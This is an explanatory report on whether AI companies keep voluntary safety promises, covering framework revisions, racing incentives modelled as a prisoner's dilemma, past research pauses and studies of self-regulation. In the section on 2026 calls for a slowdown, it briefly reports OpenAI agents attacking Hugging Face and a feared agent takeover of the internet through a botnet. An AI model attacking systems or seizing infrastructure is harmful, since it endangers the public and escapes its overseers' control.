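Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that anybody checks whether the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to outside audits. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for committing to an annual external audit of its compliance. Anthropic got 75% because its outside reviewers check whether it followed its procedures but not whether its safeguards work. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10% because they mentioned outside experts but didn't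 commit to an independent audit. These scores measure only written commitments, so even a company with a high score may never have been audited.

### The missing computing power

OpenAI made an unusually precise promise in July 2023. It set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and pledged to devote to the problem, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

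Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI didn't publish figures showing whether it had kept the pledge. It could argue that it had until 2027 to use the computing power, or that other teams' safety research counts toward it.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised share would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. This was a promise to fund research, not to hold back a model, but a company that won't give up a modest amount of computing power for safety may find it even harder to cancel a launch.

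### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, though it had promised the White House that it would publish one for each significant new model. Google said the release was experimental, but anybody could use the model, and rivals' customers were trying it. Google published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, TIME reported. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

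xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a safety report on 20 August, six weeks later. An adviser to the company said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. The company had also missed its own deadline in May for a final safety framework, which it published in August as well.

A company that publishes its report late may still have run the tests, but outside experts can't point out a mistake before the public starts using the model. If a company is allowed to call a widely available model experimental, it can postpone its report for as long as it keeps that label.

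### OpenAI's new wording in April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this limit with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and added its exception for competitors.

OpenAI explained the exception by arguing that a competitor's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone, which limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. This is sometimes true. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a filter on ChatGPT stops very few determined people. But a second unprotected model could add to the danger if it were easier to use or reached more people, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to exclude such cases.

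Max Tegmark was among the critics of the change (Fortune, 2025). Critics also objected that OpenAI had made its tests for political disinformation voluntary. The new framework no longer required the company to test for persuasion, the only area in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's risk above low.

OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the exception for competitors. When it found Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, it strengthened its safeguards. The exception still makes the promise less useful to the public, because people can no longer know what OpenAI will do without knowing what other developers will do.

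### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still committed the company to pausing training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had.

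Anthropic's old promise already had exceptions. The chief executive and a colleague could approve temporary measures instead of a pause, and the company expected stronger restrictions to be rare. In a footnote, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It said that it would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

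On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

The table compares the main changes at the two companies.

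| Promise | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on releasing a dangerous model | Only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower (2023) | Only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (2025) |
| OpenAI on competitors | No such exception (2023) | "we may adjust our requirements" (2025) |
| Anthropic on training | "we will pause training" until security is sufficient (2025) | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if competitors have strong safeguards that it doesn't match (2026) |
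| Anthropic on competitors | May lower safeguards after a competitor passes a threshold without them (2025) | No unilateral commitment to the industry-wide recommendations (2026) |

The remaining obligations apply only to "highly capable" models, which the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines roughly as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are being careful, it must delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

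Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate security, and can't tell how far ahead or how careful its competitors are. Under the old policy, it would have had to pause unless it could show that a competitor had already gone ahead without protection. Under the new policy, it may continue because it lacks the evidence that would require it to delay. Such evidence will often be missing, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. A rival had a comparable model on sale within about three weeks of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview.

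### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for stronger models. It cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

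An executive told TIME that Anthropic eased its safety restrictions because it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The uncertainty of tests is a real problem, but the old policy already dealt with it by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. The argument about impossible safeguards is better, since nobody gains from a promise that a company is bound to break. Anthropic also deserves some credit for refusing to set itself an easy standard and claim to meet it. But under the old promise, the company was supposed to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards.

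Anthropic also acknowledged that the danger it feared, pausing while careless competitors take the lead, "has not yet arisen". A footnote in its earlier policy would have let it respond once that happened. By changing the policy in advance, Anthropic avoided having to show that a competitor's conduct justified using the footnote's exception.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy and published its reasons, so it didn't secretly violate a rule that was in force. But people who had relied on the company to stop when its safeguards fell short can no longer count on that. Ruth, the hypothetical chemistry teacher, expected a company to decide that its threshold was badly drafted just when it became expensive to follow. Anthropic made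 its decision earlier and more openly than that, but the result for her is much the same.

The rewrite improved transparency in some ways. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside reviewers must assess the report and may publish their criticisms. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, weighed these gains against the chance that other developers will weaken their promises too (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

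### Smaller revisions

Anthropic had adjusted its promises before. After the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged that neither lapse had put anyone at much risk. It then extended the deadline to six months and removed the fixed margin. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new danger level by the time it built models at the level below.

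On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from employees with privileged access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed this standard. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with weapons were far more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it. That is plausible, but the timing suggests that it might not have met the original standard on launch day.

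Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, and AI develops so quickly that a policy nobody could revise would soon be useless. But revisions make claims of compliance harder for outsiders to interpret, because a company can truthfully say it follows its policy just after loosening it.

Anthropic has also held back models when its policy didn't require it to. The 2025 version had no threshold for hacking, only a plan to keep studying it, and the 2026 version didn't add one, so the policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The six-week delay of November 2026 doesn't seem to fit either of the remaining obligations, since OpenAI was selling a close alternative. In April Anthropic had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, but readers could not have predicted either decision from the policy.

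### Which promises are now law

California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Publishing a safety report six weeks after a model's release, as happened with Grok 4, would now probably be illegal in California.

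California's fine is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in about that much every 20 minutes, on average, from April to June 2026. The prospect of a public court case may deter a company more than the fine.

The European Union comes closest to enforcing the promise from Seoul. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly includes a step for making this judgement. The developer judges first, but the European Commission can challenge its decision.

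California requires a company to follow its own written framework, but doesn't require the framework to include a promise to pause. A company that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets the state's requirements through a different framework, while OpenAI keeps the practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" in its Preparedness Framework. Either company could therefore drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary document without breaking the California law.

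## Why does restraint hold in some cases and break in others?

Developers have tended to hold a model back while waiting put them at little disadvantage, and to release it once a rival was selling something similar. This can happen even when developers are careful and honest, because in a race each company can sincerely prefer that everyone wait and still do better by releasing. Pauses have lasted in other fields, but mostly where few people had to agree and little money was at stake.

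### Two developers with a dangerous model

Suppose two developers, North and South, have each finished a model that can find flaws in hospital computers. Each can release it now or spend three months on better safeguards. The table gives invented profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with North's first.

| | South waits | South releases |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| North releases | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

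If South waits, North earns 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If South releases, North earns 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Whatever South does, North earns more by releasing, and South is in the same position. Both therefore release and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the hospitals, which have even more reason than North and South to want both companies to wait.

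Now suppose the two companies face the same choice with every new generation of models. Each waits as long as the other does, but once either has released early, both release early from then on. The first developer to release early gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If δ is the probability of another round, waiting is at least as good when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4. Restraint can therefore hold if another round is at least 40% likely, but not if a developer thinks the next model will settle the race, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

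That calculation assumes South notices immediately. Anyone can see a public release, but a secret training run is much harder to spot. If South needs two rounds to notice, North earns 8 twice before South punishes it. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.4, so another round has to be at least 63% likely for restraint to hold.

Liability can make waiting the better choice even in a single round. If a developer that releases early expects to pay 3 in damages, North earns 5 by releasing when South waits and 0 when South releases, less than it would earn by waiting in either case. Any expected cost above 2 would be enough. A 10% chance of a $3 billion judgment has an expected cost of 3, but California's maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.01, well below that threshold.

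A lead over rivals also changes the payoffs. If South's model is much weaker, North loses few customers by waiting while South releases, and might earn 4 in that case instead of 1. South still releases, but North now prefers waiting (4) to releasing (3). A leader can therefore hold back alone without losing out until its lead disappears. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though it kept the model restricted for about six weeks after a rival model with similar hacking skills was on sale.

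Restraint is more likely to break when there are more competitors. Suppose another round is 50% likely, each rival has a 90% chance of waiting in any round, and a single early release permanently ends everyone's restraint. With one rival, North's expected total is 10.55 if it waits and 10.50 if it releases, so it narrowly prefers to wait. With two rivals, the chance that both wait falls to 81%. North's expected total is then 9.45 if it waits and 10.05 if it releases, so it releases.

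### What rivals know about each other

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

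In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, because it adds risk only if the team would have won anyway, and each of *n* identical teams wins equally often. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the added risk, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

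Armstrong and colleagues repeated the analysis for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know every team's. With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

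In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has to accept low safety to have a chance of winning. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to compete, so the risk is greatest when the two are close in skill.

This result is consistent with the benefit of noticing a broken promise quickly, because the two involve different kinds of information. A developer can wait more easily if it learns that a rival has kept its safeguards, but less easily if it learns that the rival is only a week behind. AI developers learn a lot about their rivals' progress from launches and test scores, but they get very little information about whether those rivals have kept their safeguards.

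The model has one race, one winner and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. In practice, AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, so the percentages are useful for comparing conditions but not as forecasts.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom" and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

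Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some of the most useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging". Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. The law has good reason to restrict such agreements, since joint restraint doubles both companies' profits in the table above.

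*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Sam Altman that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, that evening. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. On 29 September the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

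Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Such a law would make cheating easier to detect and sometimes remove the option of releasing a model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that, on the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits that developers could cross only after proving their safeguards.

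Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture" as well. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen contrasted this with safety advocates' long-standing argument that small models are risky too, especially ones that people can download and customise. That argument supports regulating small models, but the plan's rules on testing and evaluators refer to frontier models and frontier companies. They probably wouldn't cover most of the small models Sacks had in mind. His objection is stronger for a start-up that reaches the frontier and has to pay for the same audits as Google.

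Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and developers to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects contested decisions if officials can block models, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

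### Can one developer stop alone?

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause AI together. Quartz (2026) named Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro as the writers. The company warned that a pause by one developer would do little for safety, according to *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put more faith in individual action. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until developers share safety standards, in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026).

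Anthropic's argument is correct for a long pause, which gives rivals time to take its customers, but "cannot" exaggerates the difficulty. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. He evidently thinks stopping alone is possible but very expensive.

Developers can bear shorter delays. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can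 move a share price in one day, but investors clearly didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

Measures that developers can easily accept also gain little time. Lifland, whose organisation models AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would postpone it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the 14-day wait was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

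Amodei also believes that a careful company can change what its rivals do. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If so, waiting alone earns more than the 1 in the table, because it attracts staff and perhaps customers. But North would wait while South released only if waiting earned more than 3. Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic then encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

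The amount of money at stake also matters. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of more than $30 trillion while its chief executive called for caution. And a company that calls for a law gives up nothing until the law passes. A few weeks before the November essay, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

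"We cannot stop alone" can therefore be a sincere account of the incentives or an excuse, depending on what a company is refusing to do. It is a good reason not to promise a two-year pause, but a poor one for denying access to outside evaluators or refusing a delay of a few weeks, which Anthropic has shown it can manage.

### Who controls the company

Shareholders can make it harder to hold back a model by replacing managers who give up sales. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 to go public includes unusual protection against this, according to Fortune. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.

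The structure lets Anthropic's leaders accept lower profits for a while, but it can't make them want to. An ordinary shareholder who thinks they are being reckless can't outvote them. The structure also doesn't change any payoff in the table, since customers can still go to a rival. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the share sale, and employees who own shares have their own reasons to want a high share price. The trust's power doesn't expire, but the company can amend it.

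Formal control can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That may be true, but investors' disappointment with OpenAI's growth was another reason to wait.

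### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

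The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders who could withdraw their money from anyone who ignored the rules. Hardly anyone had a product to sell, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened only in 1976. Paul Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions and so could speak more freely, and that the spread of commercial research had made such an agreement harder to repeat.

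The pause in research on H5N1 bird flu came closer to breaking down. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including the heads of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. Researchers with US funding then had to wait for new government rules.

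A voluntary pause can outlast its deadline when the same few people control the work and their funders want the pause to continue. This pause covered only new experiments, however, and both teams published their existing results in 2012. It also didn't settle the question, and in October 2014 the US government began a three-year suspension of funding for some research of this kind.

### The chemical industry's promise

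A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to follow codes on safety and pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, says it began in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, undisciplined or untrustworthy. At first, nobody outside the chemical industry checked whether Responsible Care's members followed its codes, and the association didn't expel those that failed to.

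King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing plants whose owners had joined with plants whose owners hadn't. They used plants' reports to the US government on their toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size and products. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

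Lenox told a student newspaper that the whole industry was becoming cleaner in those years, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). A member could therefore wrongly credit the programme for its falling emissions, and only a comparison with non-members would reveal the mistake. An AI developer that cites its safer models as evidence that voluntary commitments work could be making the same mistake.

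Companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution. To account for this, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used factors that influenced whether a firm joined but shouldn't otherwise have changed how much it polluted. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents.

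Companies kept the part of the promise about preventing accidents better than the part about reducing pollution, probably because an explosion damages their own plant, injures their workers and appears on the news, while slow pollution mostly harms other people and is hard to trace. The evidence on voluntary programmes in general is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial dispute in which some researchers find that these programmes reduce pollution quite effectively.

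Lenox explains that members might slack because the whole industry suffers from one company's scandal and benefits from a good reputation, so each company is tempted to leave the expensive work to others. From 2005 the association required every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King has since written that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

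### The same conditions in AI

| Condition | Asilomar | H5N1 | Responsible Care | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | A small research field | 39 researchers | Nearly 200 companies | A handful of US developers, plus Chinese rivals |
| Low cost | Yes, no products yet | Yes, mostly delayed papers | No, continuing expense | Only for short delays |
| Short duration | 7 months | 1 year | No end date | Mostly weeks |
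| Outside verification | Colleagues and funders | Funders and safety officials | None at first | Just beginning |
| Credible threat of law | Yes, through grants | Yes, through grants | Weak | Uncertain |
| Did restraint hold? | Yes | Yes | Pollution fell more slowly than elsewhere | Some short delays held, but no general slowdown |

There are few enough American frontier developers that they can all meet, and they did in September. China is the obstacle to a long slowdown. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and argues that democracies can't slow down by more than that without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

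Verification has improved the most. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data would have been hard to imagine in 2023, and it produced a finding that was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down. But Anthropic invited the reviewers and could stop inviting them, whereas a biologist in 1976 had to accept oversight from the National Institutes of Health to keep its funding.

The threat of legislation was probably strongest in September, when members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. If developers supported a slowdown partly because they feared harsher rules, they had less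 reason to support it in December than in September.

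## Does belief in self-restraint weaken demand for regulation?

It can. In experiments on environmental rules, people wanted less government action once they heard that every company in an industry would restrain itself, even if the companies were doing fairly little. The evidence on AI is thinner. Americans who trust AI companies are somewhat less keen to slow AI down, but most Americans want binding rules. A company that holds back a dangerous model may remind people why they want those rules.

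### Tuna, cars and plastic packaging

Political scientists use the term regulatory preemption for cases where an industry's voluntary measures reduce support for binding rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) is the best evidence that this happens. The researchers ran experiments with 1,708 American adults, two groups of environmental activists and two samples of government officials. The activists were 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change.

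One of the six issues was bluefin tuna. Participants read that some people want the US government to ban its sale because stocks are very low, while others oppose a ban because it would cost jobs. After giving their own opinion, they read about a voluntary programme in which either all or half of tuna fishing companies would agree to stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where bluefin live. They then gave their opinion on the ban again, and once more after the researchers changed the share of companies taking part.

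The other issues followed the same pattern. For plastic packaging, a strong programme meant at least 70% recycled content and a weak one meant 30%. The table shows how far support for regulation fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is the average of the results Malhotra and colleagues give for the first, second and third issue each person considered.

| Who answered | All companies, strong programme | All companies, weak programme | Half the companies, strong programme | Half the companies, weak programme |
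|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Petition signers | 18 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Officials (2015 sample) | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The number of companies taking part mattered far more than how much each one did. A weak programme across the whole industry reduced Audubon supporters' demand for regulation almost five times as much as a strong programme at half the companies. Ordinary Americans also responded to the number of companies. In two follow-up experiments on tuna and insecticides, with about 2,000 people each, they did not distinguish between strong and weak programmes.

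Support for regulation can fall less when even a few companies refuse to join a programme. In 2016 the researchers asked 608 officials about programmes with between 50% and 100% of companies taking part. Support fell by about 8 points when 95% joined and by 13 or 14 points when everyone did. An earlier version of the paper that Malhotra and colleagues circulated in 2017 reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part. The published version makes the more cautious claim that the effect is strongest in that case.

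Changes of this size could decide a political contest. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) described for a general audience, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when companies did nothing, 16% after the whole industry joined a weak programme, and 4% after a strong one. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" (greenwashing means exaggerating how much a company does for the environment).

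People can reasonably want less regulation after a voluntary programme. If every fishing company really stays out of 40% of the tuna's waters, a ban is less urgent, while the jobs it would eliminate are as valuable as before. The worrying result is that companies can get most of the political benefit from the weaker programme. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had nearly 200 members and at first no outside checks, so it would have scored well on breadth whatever its members did.

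### What the experiments leave open

Participants had to assume that companies would do what they had agreed to do. The experiments therefore measure how people react to restraint that works, rather than to a promise that might not hold. A participant who knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their safety promises would probably react less to a new promise.

Five of the six proposed regulations were also bans, and the sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon. Someone could stop supporting a ban on plastic packaging because manufacturers recycle more, but still want a law that makes manufacturers report how much they recycle. Most current proposals for frontier AI are closer to the reporting law than to the ban, because they would require developers to test models, publish the results or let a government agency examine a model before release.

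Asking people the same question three times might have encouraged them to change their answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in the two follow-up experiments by asking some participants only once, after describing the programme. The effects were about the same.

The order of the scenarios did matter. Among Audubon supporters who had not yet heard about an industry-wide programme, a programme at half the companies reduced support for regulation by 4 to 6 points. It barely reduced support among those who had already considered the whole industry joining. A single AI developer's restraint might likewise weaken support for regulation among people who think only about that company, until someone points out that its rivals are not holding back.

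### When someone calls the promise hollow

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) used descriptions closer to what companies publish. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults of voting age read about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, a second read about the industry's voluntary measures, and a third read the second group's text followed by a magazine article that accused the companies of greenwashing. In the plastic version of the text on voluntary measures, retailers called themselves pioneers in environmental protection and promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste.

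The companies' claims alone didn't significantly reduce support for regulation in either industry. The largest fall was 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, in support for making retailers report on their use of plastic. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.49 to a rise of 0.05. A fall of 0.49 would equal about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, less than the falls of 9 to 14 points that weak industry-wide programmes caused among American activists and officials.

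The results may differ because the Swiss participants had to decide for themselves whether to believe the companies, whereas the Americans could take the programme for granted. Support for legislation against disposable products was also already high, at 5.1 out of 7, so it may have been hard to raise or lower. The countries and the proposed laws differed as well. I give the most weight to the first explanation, because people who read an AI developer's announcement must also judge whether the company means it.

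Among people who read the accusation of greenwashing, agreement that the companies' voluntary measures substantially reduce environmental harm was 0.68 points lower on the seven-point scale than among those who read the neutral text. But support for mandatory reports and stricter legislation hardly changed. The clearest exception was support for making car importers report on their emissions, which was 0.27 points higher than among people who had read only the importers' claims.

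After reading the accusation, people on the political right and people with little interest in the environment were the most likely to increase their support for regulation. They had supported it less to begin with, so they had more room to change. Kolcava suggests that people who already favoured regulation may have suspected greenwashing all along. If AI is similar, proof that a developer broke a safety promise would damage its reputation but add little support for a bill in Congress, since most Americans already have little trust in AI companies.

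### Trust in AI companies and support for slowing down

The closest American evidence on AI comes from Bullock and colleagues, who used the 2023 survey of 1,099 adults. They compared trust in the industry with support for slowing AI development through regulation and public campaigns, and with support for banning some of it, including AI smarter than humans and the data centres that could train it.

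The researchers report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. After they adjusted for age, politics, trust in government, trust in AI itself and other traits, people with one SD more trust in the industry were 0.27 SD less supportive of slowing AI. That is about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, where one SD of support is 1.56 points. The difference shrank to 0.14 SD, or about 0.2 points, when they also adjusted for how dangerous people think AI is.

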